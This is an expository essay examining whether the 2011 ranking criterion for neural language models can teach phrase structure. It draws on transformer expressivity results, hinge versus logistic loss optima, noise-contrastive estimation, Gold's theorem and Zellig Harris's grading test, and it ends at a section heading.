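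Hahn's result on brackets depends on unlimited depth, and people rarely go beyond three levels. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, showed that transformers can handle brackets of limited depth, and gave two constructions:

- The first has one more layer than the maximum depth and decides whether a complete string is correct. In each layer, every unmatched bracket looks up the nearest unmatched symbols on either side. Matching pairs cancel, so the innermost brackets go first and the next layer deals with the ones around them.
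- The second predicts the next symbol and needs only two layers. The first layer counts opening and closing brackets to find the depth at each position. The second uses the depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

The first is closer to what a ranking criterion requires, since it takes in a whole piece of text and produces one output.

Both constructions need numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length. That is modest, since 16 bits can number 65,536 positions. Yao and colleagues also proved that hard attention can't handle even two levels of nesting with less precision. In their experiments, transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on strings longer than those in training only when each position was encoded as its fraction of the way through the string. They didn't generalise well to longer strings with two standard position encodings. So a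 network that can express a rule may still fail to learn it because of a design detail such as how it encodes position.

For transformers with fixed precision, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) compares global attention, which covers all earlier positions, with local attention, which covers only the last few. It matches each design to a logic with a small set of operators. Global attention corresponds to the operator "at some earlier position", and local attention with a window of one corresponds to "at the previous position".

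With local attention alone, the answer depends only on a fixed number of symbols at the end of the string, even with many layers, so the network can't check whether a string begins with the symbol "a". With global attention alone, it can't check whether a string ends with "a". A network with both can recognise every locally testable language. In these languages, membership depends on which blocks of a certain length occur in the string and on how it begins and ends, and the rule may combine these facts with "and", "or" and "not". Chomsky's three-state language is locally testable because such a rule can require the two ends to match. The 2011 model fails on this language because it treats each window separately. It would need a way to combine windows to get this language right, but it wouldn't need phrases.

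The combined design's logic still covers only brackets one level deep, as in "()()", and not two levels deep, as in "(()())". This agrees with the precision requirement that Yao and colleagues found. Li and Cotterell also trained networks on Wikipedia text, and the combined design with a window of one predicted it best. Their theory offers an explanation, which is that with a wider window the network can detect that something occurred among the last few symbols, but not exactly where.

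Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, ask what a transformer would need to handle phrase structure of any depth. They study context-free grammars, in which each rule rewrites one kind of phrase as a sequence of words and smaller phrases, like Chomsky's four rules for the mirror-image language. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't recognise even all the finite-state languages. They therefore let the network repeat some of its layers, with the number of repeats growing with the logarithm of the string's length or the square of that logarithm. They also add blank padding symbols, which give the network more space for computation.

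Their network asks whether a phrase of a certain kind covers a certain stretch of the string. It answers by splitting the stretch into smaller ones and checking many possible splits in parallel. If each split divides the phrase's tree into parts of roughly similar size, the process takes few steps. The cost depends on the grammar:

| Languages | Growth in repeats for length N | Growth in padding | Padding for 20 symbols, ignoring constant factors |
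|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free languages | log N | N^6 | 64,000,000 |
| Those with at most one analysis per string | (log N)^2 | N^3 | 8,000 |
| Those that also allow only one smaller phrase per rule | log N | N^2 | 400 |

The number of repeats stays small because log N grows very slowly. The padding is the obstacle in the general case, and Jerad and colleagues accept that it may be impractical. The constructions that need less padding don't directly cover English, where a sentence like "I saw the man with the telescope" has two analyses. However, these are the requirements of particular methods, and better ones may exist. In experiments, networks with repeated layers and padding often did better than fixed ones, by four to eight percentage points on the harder languages.

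## What the ranking criterion teaches a model

Training moves a network towards phrase structure only if phrase structure helps lower the loss. To see what the ranking criterion rewards, suppose the window is as wide as necessary and the network can give any score to any text. The criterion then has a minimum, and fairly simple arithmetic gives the scores that reach it.

### The case against cross-entropy

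Collobert and colleagues' first objection to cross-entropy was that it left a model too little to learn. Entropy measures how hard text is to predict, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A 1978 gambling experiment estimated that human predictors needed about 1.25 bits per character. The best n-gram model the group cited needed 1.46, and the difference is the 0.2 bits in their argument.

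The figure looks small because it is an average per character. Over a 100-character sentence it adds up to 20 bits, so the human predictor gives the actual sentence about a million times the probability that the n-gram model does. Grammar could account for much of that difference.

There was also more to gain than the human experiments suggested. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the code length of four modern models, which is the average number of bits it takes to encode the next piece of text using the model's predictions. With 100 characters of context, the models were within the range that Claude Shannon had measured for people in 1951. With more context, the code length for general web text went on falling out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. (Poetry did seem to reach a plateau.)

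Today's large language models learn mainly by predicting the next token with cross-entropy, and they write fluent, grammatical English, so the worry that cross-entropy offers too little to learn from has not held up. But these models needed far more text and far larger networks than anyone had in 2011, and the 2011 group said that closing the gap would require "high capacity models".

Another part of the complaint, that a model's entropy reveals little about its syntax, has more support. The four models' entropies differed noticeably with under 100 characters of context, but three agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. Scheibner and colleagues infer that a model can compress long texts well while missing some of the short-range structure that comes from spelling and grammar. This is a reason not to use entropy to test a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that training on cross-entropy fails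 to teach grammar.

The group's remaining point was that frequent phrases dominate the cross-entropy. A mistake in a common phrase does add more to the total than the same mistake in a rare one, but a single badly predicted word can also add a lot. If a model gives a rare but legal word a probability of one in a million, that word adds about 20 bits to the loss when it appears. Whether ranking treats rare phrases any better depends on the scores that minimise the ranking criterion.

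### The best scores for one context

Take the context "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", and suppose that the dictionary contains only three words. In real text, "are" fills the gap 45% of the time, "were" 30% and "lay" 25%. The ranking criterion draws replacements uniformly, so every word is equally likely to be the replacement. Leaving out constants, the average loss is

L = Σ (over v) Σ (over w ≠ v) p(v) × max{0, 1 − s(v) + s(w)}

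where p(v) is the probability that v is the real word and s(v) is the score of the window with v in it. Machine learning researchers call the function max{0, 1 − gap} the hinge loss. Some possible scores give these losses:

| are | were | lay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.85 |

If "are" scores 1 and "were" and "lay" both score 0, the loss is zero when "are" is the real word, because it leads each of the others by the required one point. When "were" is real, it falls short of the required lead by 2 against "are" and by 1 against "lay", which adds 0.30 × 3 = 0.90 to the loss. Likewise, "lay" adds 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The total of 1.65 is the lowest possible, so the best scores for "were" and "lay" are equal, although "were" is more common.

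A small change to the scores shows why. Raising the score of "were" reduces the loss against both rivals when "were" is the real word, by 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 per point on average. It increases the loss when either of the other words is real, by 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 per point on average. Raising "are" along with "were", to preserve the gap between them, doesn't help either, because it reduces the loss by only 0.30 per point and increases it by 2 × 0.25 = 0.50.

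If the error "is" replaces "lay", and the probabilities are 0.70 for "are", 0.29 for "were" and 0.01 for "is", the best scores are 2, 1 and 0, with no ties and a loss of 0.63. *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking* (Uematsu and Lee, 2017) derives the best hinge scores for any three items. With uniform replacements, its conditions for avoiding ties are that the most probable word is more probable than the other two together and the second is more than twice as probable as the third.

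They also proved that, for any number of items, the best scores of neighbouring items in the ranking differ by exactly 0 or 1 if the best scores are unique apart from adding the same constant to all of them. A less probable word never scores above a more probable one, but many words can share a score.

Ties are most likely to matter for rare words. By the same calculation, a word in a dictionary of 100,000 rises above the lowest score only if its probability exceeds roughly the combined probability of all the words with the lowest two scores, divided by 100,000. If those words together have a tenth of the probability, the cut-off is one in a million. A grammatical but unusual verb such as "jingle" could easily fall below it in a given context, and would then get the same score as "jingles" or "banana".

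At its exact minimum, the hinge loss doesn't separate the rarest legal phrases from errors. This is a problem for the 2011 argument, because the group chose ranking partly to give rare legal phrases enough weight. A real network may do better than this calculation suggests, because it uses the same embeddings and weights in every context, so what it learns about common verbs can carry over to "jingle".

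### A smooth version of the loss

The ties come from the shape of the hinge, not from ranking as such. Another common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the real window's score minus the corrupted window's. This function decreases smoothly and never quite reaches zero. Let s be the score of "are" minus the score of "were" in the first example. The part of the loss that involves these two words is

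0.45 × log(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.30 × log(1 + e^s)

The slope is zero where e^s = 0.45/0.30, so the best gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. In general, the best gap between two words is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With the lowest score set to zero, the two losses compare like this:

| Word probabilities | Best hinge scores | Best logistic scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.59, 0.18, 0 |
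| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 2, 1, 0 | 4.25, 3.37, 0 |

The best logistic gaps for different pairs of words are always compatible, because the gap between the first and third words is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and logarithms of ratios add up in the same way. The best hinge gaps can conflict. For any single pair of unequal words, the hinge loss is lowest when the gap is exactly 1, however unequal they are. Gao and Zhou (2012) point out in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that three items can't all be one point apart, since two gaps of 1 make a gap of 2. The best hinge scores therefore can't give every pair its best gap, and some pairs end up tied.

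The logistic scores determine the word probabilities. In the first example, raising e to each score gives 1.8, 1.2 and 1, and dividing these by their total, 4, recovers 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. A network learns the same probabilities from masked-word prediction, where researchers hide a word and train the network with cross-entropy to guess it from the words on both sides. Logistic ranking and masked-word prediction therefore have the same ideal solution if both networks see the full context.

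The link is closer still, because the logistic loss is itself a cross-entropy. It measures how well the network identifies which of two words was in the text. Ordinary cross-entropy training uses the same task, but the network chooses from the entire dictionary.

Even the logistic version compares only windows that differ only in the middle word, so adding 5 to every score in one context changes none of the gaps and leaves the loss the same. The criterion therefore doesn't determine whether a good window about keys should outscore a bad window about football. Training fixes only a separate scale for each context, although the 2011 paper's word "acceptability" suggests one scale for all texts.

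This doesn't matter for a minimal pair that differs in one word, because the rest of the sentence is the same in both versions. Its probability cancels, so the gap equals the log ratio of the two whole sentences' probabilities. Comparing sentences that differ in several words would mean changing one word at a time and adding up the gaps, and some of the intermediate strings would be nonsense that was absent from the network's training data.

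### What a ranking loss keeps

Statisticians call a training loss consistent with a goal if minimizing the loss, given unlimited data, also achieves the goal as well as possible. Gao and Zhou considered the goal of scoring a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one as often as possible, with ties counting as half an error. They proved that the logistic and exponential losses are consistent with this goal but the pairwise hinge loss is not.

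Squaring the hinge is enough to fix the ordering. In the first example, the best scores for "are", "were" and "lay" become about 0.29, 0.09 and 0, which is the right order. However, the gaps between these scores are not the logarithms of the probability ratios, so recovering the probabilities takes a different calculation.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012) were much more pessimistic in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*. They found that common convex pairwise losses, including the logistic, can fail to give the best ranking even when the data contain little conflict. But they were studying problems such as web search, where each person compares only some of the results, preferences vary in strength, and the comparisons can form almost any pattern. Corrupted windows are much simpler because the real word is ranked above every other word in the dictionary. Duchi and colleagues also show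 that a smooth pairwise loss is consistent when it compares each item with all the others and weights the comparisons by the item's relevance. If relevance means being the real word, this loss is the 2011 criterion with the hinge smoothed out.

The hinge loss preserves the order of the words by probability, apart from ties, but not how much more probable one word is than another. The logistic loss also preserves the ratios between probabilities. If predicting words accurately depends on phrase structure, then ranking them accurately with the logistic loss depends on it just as much. This is a good answer to the doubt about whether ranking has the "conceptual capability" to capture hierarchy, but it applies only at the minimum of the loss. A finite network trained for four weeks on one corpus may not get close to that minimum.

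### Good English among the corruptions

Some corrupted windows, such as those with "were" in place of "are", are good English. The calculations above still hold for them, because they never assume that a replacement is wrong. "Were" loses some comparisons to "are" in this context and wins others, and the logistic scores settle where the wins and losses balance. Grammatical replacements therefore don't distort the logistic scores in the long run. However, the criterion measures how probable a word is in its context, not whether it is grammatical, so a frequent mistake can score higher than a correct but unusual word, as it can with cross-entropy.

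A second objection is that the ranking criterion weights contexts by frequency exactly as cross-entropy does, though this was supposed to be a weakness of cross-entropy. The 2011 group drew its training windows from running text, so a context that occurs a thousand times gets about a thousand times as many training steps as one that occurs once. Counting each distinct window only once would change little, because most 11-word strings are rare anyway, and the common short phrases inside them would still appear in a huge number of windows.

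The hinge somewhat reduces the influence of frequent phrases, because the easy ones eventually reach the one-point margin and stop affecting the network. But common contexts with several good continuations never stop affecting it. In the example with "lay", the best possible scores reduce the loss only from 2.00 to 1.65. Frequent phrases will therefore also have a large influence on the value of the ranking criterion, which the group used to choose between models.

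Uniform replacement also means that rare words appear far more often as replacements than as correct answers. With one replacement for each window, a single pass through the 631 million words of Wikipedia draws each of the 100,000 dictionary words about 6,300 times. A word that occurs 100 times in the text is therefore the correct answer in 100 comparisons and treated as wrong in about 6,300. Most of those 6,300 windows are bad English, so ranking them lower is usually right, but the criterion still treats rare and common phrases unequally.

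### Other ways to make negatives

Replacements that are too obviously bad may be a bigger problem in practice than good ones. Suppose that "are" makes up 0.3% of the Wikipedia text, or about 1.9 million words. The chance of drawing "is" as the replacement is one in 100,000, so a full pass through the text contains only about 19 direct comparisons between a real "are" and a false "is". The network could still learn agreement indirectly, by comparing both verbs with many other words, but easy comparisons, such as those with "banana", soon stop contributing to the hinge loss.

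Another way to make negative examples is to alter the real sentence without bringing in new words, as *Contrastive Estimation* (Smith and Eisner, 2005) does. It gives each real sentence a "neighborhood" of copies with, for example, one word deleted or two adjacent words swapped. Training increases the probability of the real sentence relative to these copies. Smith and Eisner call the copies "implicit negative evidence" and do not treat them as definitely wrong. In their example, "Natural language is a delicate thing", deleting a random word leaves an ungrammatical sentence two times out of three.

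They tested the method on part-of-speech tagging, which means deciding whether each word is a noun, a verb and so on. The models had a dictionary of possible tags and up to 96,000 words of untagged newspaper text. On the full 96,000 words, the accuracy for ambiguous words was:

| Source of negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All strings of the same length | 78.9% |
| Swapping two adjacent words | 74.7% |
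| None (standard unsupervised training) | 60.9% |
| Deleting one word | 59.9% |
| Random guessing | 35.1% |

Swapping words helped a great deal, but deleting them didn't help at all. Smith and Eisner explain that deleting a word often does very little damage, so a model can learn to prefer the full sentence without the usual word classes. This matters for the 2011 criterion because the choice of corruption affects what a limited model learns. That criterion replaces the middle word, which tests which words fit a given slot. The replacement almost never produces a sentence with its words in the wrong order, so the network gets little direct training in rejecting such sentences.

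In *A Discriminative Language Model with Pseudo-Negative Samples*, Okanohara and Tsujii (2007) trained an n-gram model to generate negatives that are much harder to spot. These are complete sentences that tend to be plausible a few words at a time but make no sense as a whole. One contains the phrase "animated discussions about prospects for trade barriers or regulations on the rules". A native speaker who checked a sample of the generated sentences marked all but one as incorrect, and took 25 seconds per sentence on average.

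A model that relies on short stretches of text cannot reliably tell these negatives from real sentences. In a test with equal numbers of real and generated sentences, a simple classifier that added up evidence from three-word sequences was right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Classifiers that could combine several pieces of evidence reached about 74%. ELECTRA, a later model, took its replacement words from a small neural network, which also makes them hard to spot.

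It is less clear that hard negatives of this kind teach syntax. Okanohara and Tsujii ran two parsers on a sample of real and generated sentences, and the parsers found an analysis for every generated one. They concluded that syntax doesn't distinguish the two. That may be too strong, since wide-coverage parsers usually find some analysis for almost any string. But a classifier could still reject many of the generated sentences because of their meaning, without learning anything about phrases.

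Gutmann and Hyvärinen's noise-contrastive estimation has the clearest mathematical basis of these methods. It trains a model to tell real data from samples of a known "noise" distribution, so the model learns the probabilities of the data without summing scores over every possible item. The original method was for models with only one such sum to estimate. A language model needs a different sum for each context, and a dictionary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 possible ten-word contexts.

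*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares two ways to train a model to distinguish real words from noise. In the binary version, the model classifies each word separately as real or noise. This recovers the right probabilities if the scores can be set up so that their normalizing total is the same in every context, which is a demanding condition. In the ranking version, the model picks the real word out of a set that also contains noise words. Raising or lowering all the scores in a context by the same amount doesn't affect this choice, so the total can vary between contexts.

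The ranking version provably recovers the correct word probabilities with any number of noise words, even one, provided that the model can represent those probabilities and has unlimited data. With one noise word drawn uniformly, the ranking objective is exactly the logistic version of the 2011 criterion. Adding noise words makes the method use data more efficiently, and as their number grows, its efficiency approaches that of ordinary cross-entropy training.

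Changing the noise distribution changes the meaning of the scores. If replacements follow the overall frequencies of words, a common word appears often as a negative as well as a positive, and its general frequency cancels out. The best score then reflects how much more likely a word is in this context than in text as a whole. If replacements are drawn uniformly, general frequency remains part of the score. Ma and Collins correct for the noise distribution in their formula, so they recover the word probabilities whichever distribution they use.

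The best-known relative of these methods is word2vec, a program for learning embeddings that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Its "negative sampling" objective is binary: the model learns to distinguish real pairs of nearby words from negative pairs, which keep the first word and draw the second at random. The chance of drawing a word is proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another is drawn only 8 times as often.

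The score in word2vec is the dot product of two embeddings, one for each word. If the noise follows plain word frequencies, the ideal score is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Such a model can learn that "keys" and "cabinet" tend to occur together, but it considers only two words at a time, so it can't tell which of several nouns is the subject of a verb. This limitation comes from the model's input and simple scoring formula, so training the same model with cross-entropy wouldn't remove it.

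### Gold's theorem and invented negatives

All these methods create negative examples from text that contains only positive ones. E. Mark Gold (1967) proved a related theorem about learning a language from correct sentences alone. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the theorem and common misunderstandings of it.

In Gold's model, the learner receives sentences one after another and guesses the language after each. The sentences may come in any order and may repeat, but every sentence of the language appears at least once. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

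If an unhelpful teacher chooses the examples, no learner is guaranteed to identify every language in a class that contains {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, as well as the language of all strings of a's.

1. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses the first language.
2. The teacher then includes "aa" until the learner guesses the second language, then "aaa", and continues in this way.
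3. If the learner at some stage never makes the expected guess, the teacher stays at that stage forever, and the learner has failed on that finite language.
4. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the teacher eventually presents every string of a's. The learner has then failed on the infinite language, because it never stopped changing its mind.

All the languages in this class are finite-state, so the class of all finite-state languages is not learnable in Gold's sense either. Gold also considered an "informant", who tells the learner whether each string belongs to the language, which makes much richer classes learnable.

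Corrupted windows contain no new information about the language, although they resemble the informant's negative examples. The 2011 training program made them by altering text it already had, without an informant's knowledge of which strings are wrong. Johnson emphasises that the theorem applies to every learner, whatever its biases or strategies, so it also applies to one that invents its own negative examples.

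Learning from a corpus avoids Gold's theorem for a different reason. Gold's teacher may repeat any sentence as often as he likes, so the learner can conclude nothing from how often it appears. Ma and Collins instead assume that the examples are a random sample from a fixed distribution, so if "the keys are" occurs a thousand times and "the keys is" three times, the difference is evidence about English. The ranking criterion uses this evidence because, after "the keys", "are" will be the real word in far more comparisons than "is". The model also only has to approximate the probabilities, whereas Gold's learner has to identify the exact set of sentences in the language.

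Gold's theorem poses no special obstacle to learning hierarchical syntax. Johnson corrects the claim that it shows nested structure or relative clauses make a language unlearnable. Whether a class of languages is learnable depends on how the languages overlap, not on how complicated any one of them is. A class with just one language is always learnable, however complex its grammar, because a learner that always guesses that language is right. The class above is unlearnable even though its languages contain only strings of a's.

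## Harris's proposal that structure can be found from rankings

Collobert and colleagues answered their own objection by citing Zellig Harris's 1968 book *Mathematical Structures of Language*. Harris was Chomsky's teacher, and both described sentences using transformations, which turn one kind of sentence into another. Harris wanted to find a language's transformations by having speakers compare sentences that differ in one word.

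### Sentences made from other sentences

Harris described the structure of a sentence by relating it to simpler sentences, rather than by dividing it into parts with brackets. In his kind of analysis, "The keys that the guard lost are on the table" comes from the elementary sentences "The keys are on the table" and "The guard lost the keys". An operator turns the second into a relative clause and attaches it to the first. The structure of the sentence is the record of these steps. "Keys" and "are" belong to the same elementary sentence, no matter how many words the relative clause puts between them.

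In a later version of the theory, the operators are themselves words. Harris (1976), in *A Theory of Language Structure*, analyses "John denies Mary phoned" as follows:

denies > (John, phoned > Mary)

"Phoned" is an operator that needs one argument, "Mary". "Denies" needs two, and its second argument is the operator "phoned", which brings "Mary" along with it. Because operators can be arguments of other operators, the nesting can go on indefinitely. "John's claiming that Mary's stealing books continued was false" becomes:

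false > claim > (John, continue > steal > (Mary, books))

An operator grammar analysis of a sentence can be drawn as a tree with words, instead of phrases, at its branching points. Sentences are therefore hierarchical in operator grammar too, and Harris's dispute with Chomsky is about how to describe and discover the hierarchy.

In *Lenguaje, lógica y matemáticas* (Harris, 2013), a Spanish translation of part of the 1968 book, Harris, like Chomsky, rules out any description of language as a Markov chain of words. But he holds that a Markov chain of transformations can describe it, because every unambiguous sentence breaks down into elementary sentences and transformations in only one way.

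Harris eventually reduced his theory to four constraints, which Pereira (2000) lists in *Formal grammar and information theory*:

| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial order | A word can occur only if words of certain classes are present | "Denies" needs someone who denies and something to deny |
| Likelihood | A word occurs more readily with some words than with others | "Slept" goes with "dog" more readily than with "rock" |
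| Reduction | Speakers can shorten or drop very likely material | "John phoned and John left" becomes "John phoned and left" |
| Linearization | Speakers must put the words into a sequence | English puts "Mary" before "phoned" |

Partial order produces only simple clauses, and reduction combines them into complex ones. Pereira thinks reduction probably needs further restrictions, and that Harris said too little about linearization. Pereira suggests that Chomsky's grammar can be seen as an attempt to fill that gap with explicit mechanisms for generating sentences.

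The likelihood constraint is the closest to ranking. Harris observes that "slept" occurs readily with "John" and "dog", less with "fish", and still less with "tree", though a gardener might say that the trees slept every winter. "The vacuum slept" might appear in a child's book about the cosmos, but "Go the a" would not. For Harris, the difference between unlikely and impossible combinations determines the grammatical classes of words, and differences in likelihood among the possible combinations reflect the words' meanings.

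Phrases have likelihoods too. "Fire burned a house" is an ordinary sentence and "Fire melted a house" is a strange one, but "melted" becomes more likely than "burned" when the house is "a house made of snow". Harris points out that "house made of snow" behaves like a new word in the position of "house", with nearly the same likelihoods as "igloo". This suggests a way to find phrases from rankings, since a string of words is probably a unit if the likelihood ranking of the words around it is the same as it would be for a single word.

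### The grading test

The 1968 test uses gradings to find pairs of sentence forms that a transformation connects. It can be carried out in four steps:

1. Take a short sentence form and fix every word except one, as in "The ___ ate the fish".
2. Put different nouns in the gap, and ask speakers which of each pair of sentences is more acceptable. This puts the nouns in order.
3. Do the same with another form that uses the same classes of words, such as "The fish was eaten by the ___".
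4. Repeat with other verbs and nouns. If the two forms keep producing the same order, infer that a transformation connects them.

Suppose that speakers rank three nouns as follows, with 1 as the most acceptable:

| Sentence form | cat | worm | cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ___ ate the fish | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The fish was eaten by the ___ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The fish ate the ___ | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The active and passive forms give the same order, but swapping the nouns in the active form changes the order, because fish are more likely to eat worms than to eat cats. The gradings therefore connect "The cat ate the fish" with "The fish was eaten by the cat", even though "The fish ate the cat" shares more words with the active sentence.

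Three nouns are too few for a reliable conclusion. They have only six possible orders, so two unrelated forms with random orders would agree one time in six. With seven nouns, the forms would agree one time in 5,040. Real gradings aren't random, and a word like "cloud" might come last in many unrelated forms, so the test also needs a wide range of words.

Filling in the variables of a logical formula gives a statement that is true or false, whereas filling in a sentence form gives a sentence that is more or less acceptable. Harris argued that a transformation preserves the meaning of an elementary sentence because it preserves this order of acceptability.

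The test can also reveal different structures in sentences that look alike. "The clock ticked off a minute" has an acceptable passive, "A minute was ticked off by the clock". "He paused a minute" seems to have the same form, but nobody says "A minute was paused by him". Harris explained the difference by deriving this sentence from "He paused for a minute", so "a minute" was never the object of "paused".

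Harris had earlier relied on which word combinations occur in each form. He switched to degrees of acceptability partly because it is hard to be sure that a combination never occurs. In his *Foreword* to a collection on Harris's work, Nevin (2002) stresses that Harris treated speakers' judgments as basic data, including judgments of how acceptable a sentence is and in what contexts.

Harris admitted that the test was difficult to use. It gives no information when all the choices are equally acceptable. For example, if John and Bill are invented people, "John saw Bill" is as acceptable as "Bill saw John". He also suspected that passives in scientific writing might have a different order of acceptability from the matching actives, in which case he would hesitate to call them transforms. Even a clear result doesn't determine which form is simpler, so the linguist has to decide that on other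 grounds.

### What the 2011 criterion leaves out

The 2011 criterion closely resembles the first half of Harris's test, which compares two words in the same position. Harris then compares the gradings from different sentence forms, but the 2011 loss has no term for this. It adds up comparisons within separate windows, so a network could rank the nouns correctly in both the active and the passive without representing any connection between the two forms.

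The scores could still supply the gradings for such a comparison. For sentence forms F and G and two words a and b, calculate

g_F(a, b) = f(F with a) − f(F with b)

g_G(a, b) = f(G with a) − f(G with b)

Harris's condition is that these two gaps have the same sign for nearly every pair of words. With the logistic loss, if "cat" is 20 times as likely as "worm" in the active form and 15 times as likely in the passive, the ideal gaps are log 20 and log 15, or about 3.0 and 2.7. If "worm" is 30 times as likely as "cat" in "The fish ate the ___", the ideal gap there is about −3.4.

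A researcher could calculate these gaps after training, but then the researcher would be discovering the transformation. For the program to discover it during training, the loss would need an extra term that rewards agreement between related forms. The program would first have to identify which forms are related and which positions correspond, and that is most of what the test is supposed to reveal. It would also need word classes to define the forms, though it might get these by grouping similar embeddings. Finally, it would have to apply the transformations repeatedly to reduce a complex sentence to elementary ones.

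The network uses the same embedding for "cat" in active and passive sentences, so a change that improves one grading can improve the other. Sharing embeddings could lead the network to treat related forms alike, but networks trained with cross-entropy share them too. Masked-word prediction also provides word probabilities from which to calculate the gaps, so Harris's test gives no reason to prefer ranking over cross-entropy.

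The gradings also come from different sources. Speakers can compare "The fish was eaten by the worm" with "The fish was eaten by the cloud" even if neither sentence has ever appeared in print. A model trained on a corpus has to learn the difference from other sentences. Corpus frequencies also depend on what people choose to write about and when they prefer the passive, neither of which is the same as acceptability.

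The hinge loss makes this worse by producing ties. Ties can remove the distinction between unlikely and impossible combinations, which Harris's theory depends on, and much of the order that his test compares.

Harris also didn't explain how anyone could learn a language this way. Pereira notes that Harris proposed no specific mechanism for speakers to use these regularities, and that it isn't obvious that they hear enough language to learn them reliably. Collobert and colleagues were therefore relying on a procedure for linguists, and they had built only the first half of it.

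### Training a network to merge words

A student at the same laboratory had already tried to add hierarchy in a different way. *Semantic Vector Machines* (Etter, 2009), a master's thesis that Collobert supervised, describes an early version of the merging network that Bottou later proposed.

Etter first trained the network to reconstruct the original words from the single vector left after all the merges. The network became fairly good at this, but the word embeddings made no sense. He suspected that it was using tricks such as copying parts of its input. He then switched to ranking, with the same one-point margin as the 2011 criterion. The replaced word could be in any position, whereas the laboratory's earlier attempts to train language models this way had worked only with a fixed position.

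There are 14 possible trees for merging a five-word string and 4,862 for a ten-word string. Etter thought it would be too hard to learn how to merge vectors and which vectors to merge at the same time, so he trained the merging function on trees that he supplied. Some of these trees always merged the two leftmost pieces, and others were random.

To test the network, he replaced one word of a real string with every other word in a 1,000-word dictionary and sorted all the versions by score. A perfect network would usually put the real string near the top, though not always first, since some replacements are good English. Guessing would give an average rank of about 500. The best average rank for five-word strings was 25.45, using random trees. With ten-word strings and a 5,000-word dictionary, the best was 335.

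Left-to-right trees did no better than random ones. Etter welcomed this because it meant the network wasn't exploiting a regular pattern of merging. But the result was discouraging for anyone hoping to discover syntax. The network could distinguish real strings from damaged ones quite well using trees unrelated to phrases, so the ranking task hardly required the right trees.

At the end of the project, Etter let the trained network choose its own trees by merging, at each step, the neighbouring pair that gave the highest-scoring result. The average rank improved from about 25 to 16, which suggests that some trees suited the network better than others. However, the real string had an unfair advantage if the damaged strings had to use the tree chosen for it. A better rank also doesn't show that the trees were linguistically correct. Etter had no way to check them and could report only that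 most of the groupings made sense. Some strings had no correct tree, because he cut them from paragraphs without regard to where sentences ended, giving fragments like "on the mat . The dog was".

### The shape of the tree

Bottou proposed scoring the result of every merge, whereas Etter had scored only the final vector during training. In "((the cat) (sat (on (the mat))))", replacing "mat" with "seven" damages "the mat" and every larger phrase that contains it, but leaves "the cat" intact. To find the best tree for a new sentence, Bottou suggested keeping a stack of vectors and choosing at each step whether to add the next word or merge the top two items. Since trying every sequence of choices would take too long, the program would follow only the most promising ones.

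Bottou also saw a connection with Harris. He suggested that another module could turn the vector for a present-tense sentence into the vector for the same sentence in the past tense, which would make the module a transformation operator. It would explicitly relate two sentences, which the 2011 language models did not do. Bottou left open how far such manipulations could go.

Even if the network scores every merge, training may not select the right tree. In a strictly left-to-right tree, replacing "mat" affects only the last merge, but the network can still give the damaged sentence a lower total score. Ranking therefore favours linguists' trees only if they make damage easier to detect than other trees do.

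In a note on his web page for the paper, last edited in 2016, Bottou reported that the hope of discovering such structure had failed, and concluded that "structure discovery won't happen without a new idea". He, Collobert and Weston had found that the shape of the tree made very little difference to what a network could represent. He cited two later papers as confirmation. Scheible and Schütze found the same in sentiment classification in 2013. In 2015, Li and colleagues found that merging from left to right, as a recurrent network does, worked essentially as well as other trees on a broad range of language tasks.

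The merging network could produce good trees. Bottou had described a similar system that Socher and colleagues trained in 2010 on about a million words of newspaper text with trees drawn by linguists. It bracketed sentences about as well as the statistical parsers of the 2000s. The difficulty was getting the trees from raw text. If a network performs equally well with any tree, the loss doesn't favor one tree over another, whether it is cross-entropy or a ranking loss.

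The failure also does not mean that the networks lacked hierarchical information. Hewitt and colleagues proved that a recurrent network can store nested brackets in its units while reading from left to right. The structure a network represents can therefore be quite different from the order in which it combines words.

Later work on latent-tree learning, in which a network learns to build its own trees while training for another task, largely supported Bottou's pessimism. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2018) studied networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The best network did well at the task, but its trees varied between training runs and didn't resemble those of any standard linguistic theory. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi and colleagues, 2018) tested trees that ignore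 syntax, such as ones that split each string near the middle. These did about as well as a parser's trees, or better, on all ten tasks.

*Ordered Neurons* (Shen and colleagues, 2019) had more success by changing the design of a recurrent network. Some units keep information for longer than others, so the network can naturally store facts about large phrases in those units and facts about small phrases in the rest. After training only to predict the next word, with ordinary cross-entropy as the objective, the network produced trees that matched linguists' trees better than trees that always branch to the right.

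## What the 2011 word embeddings contained

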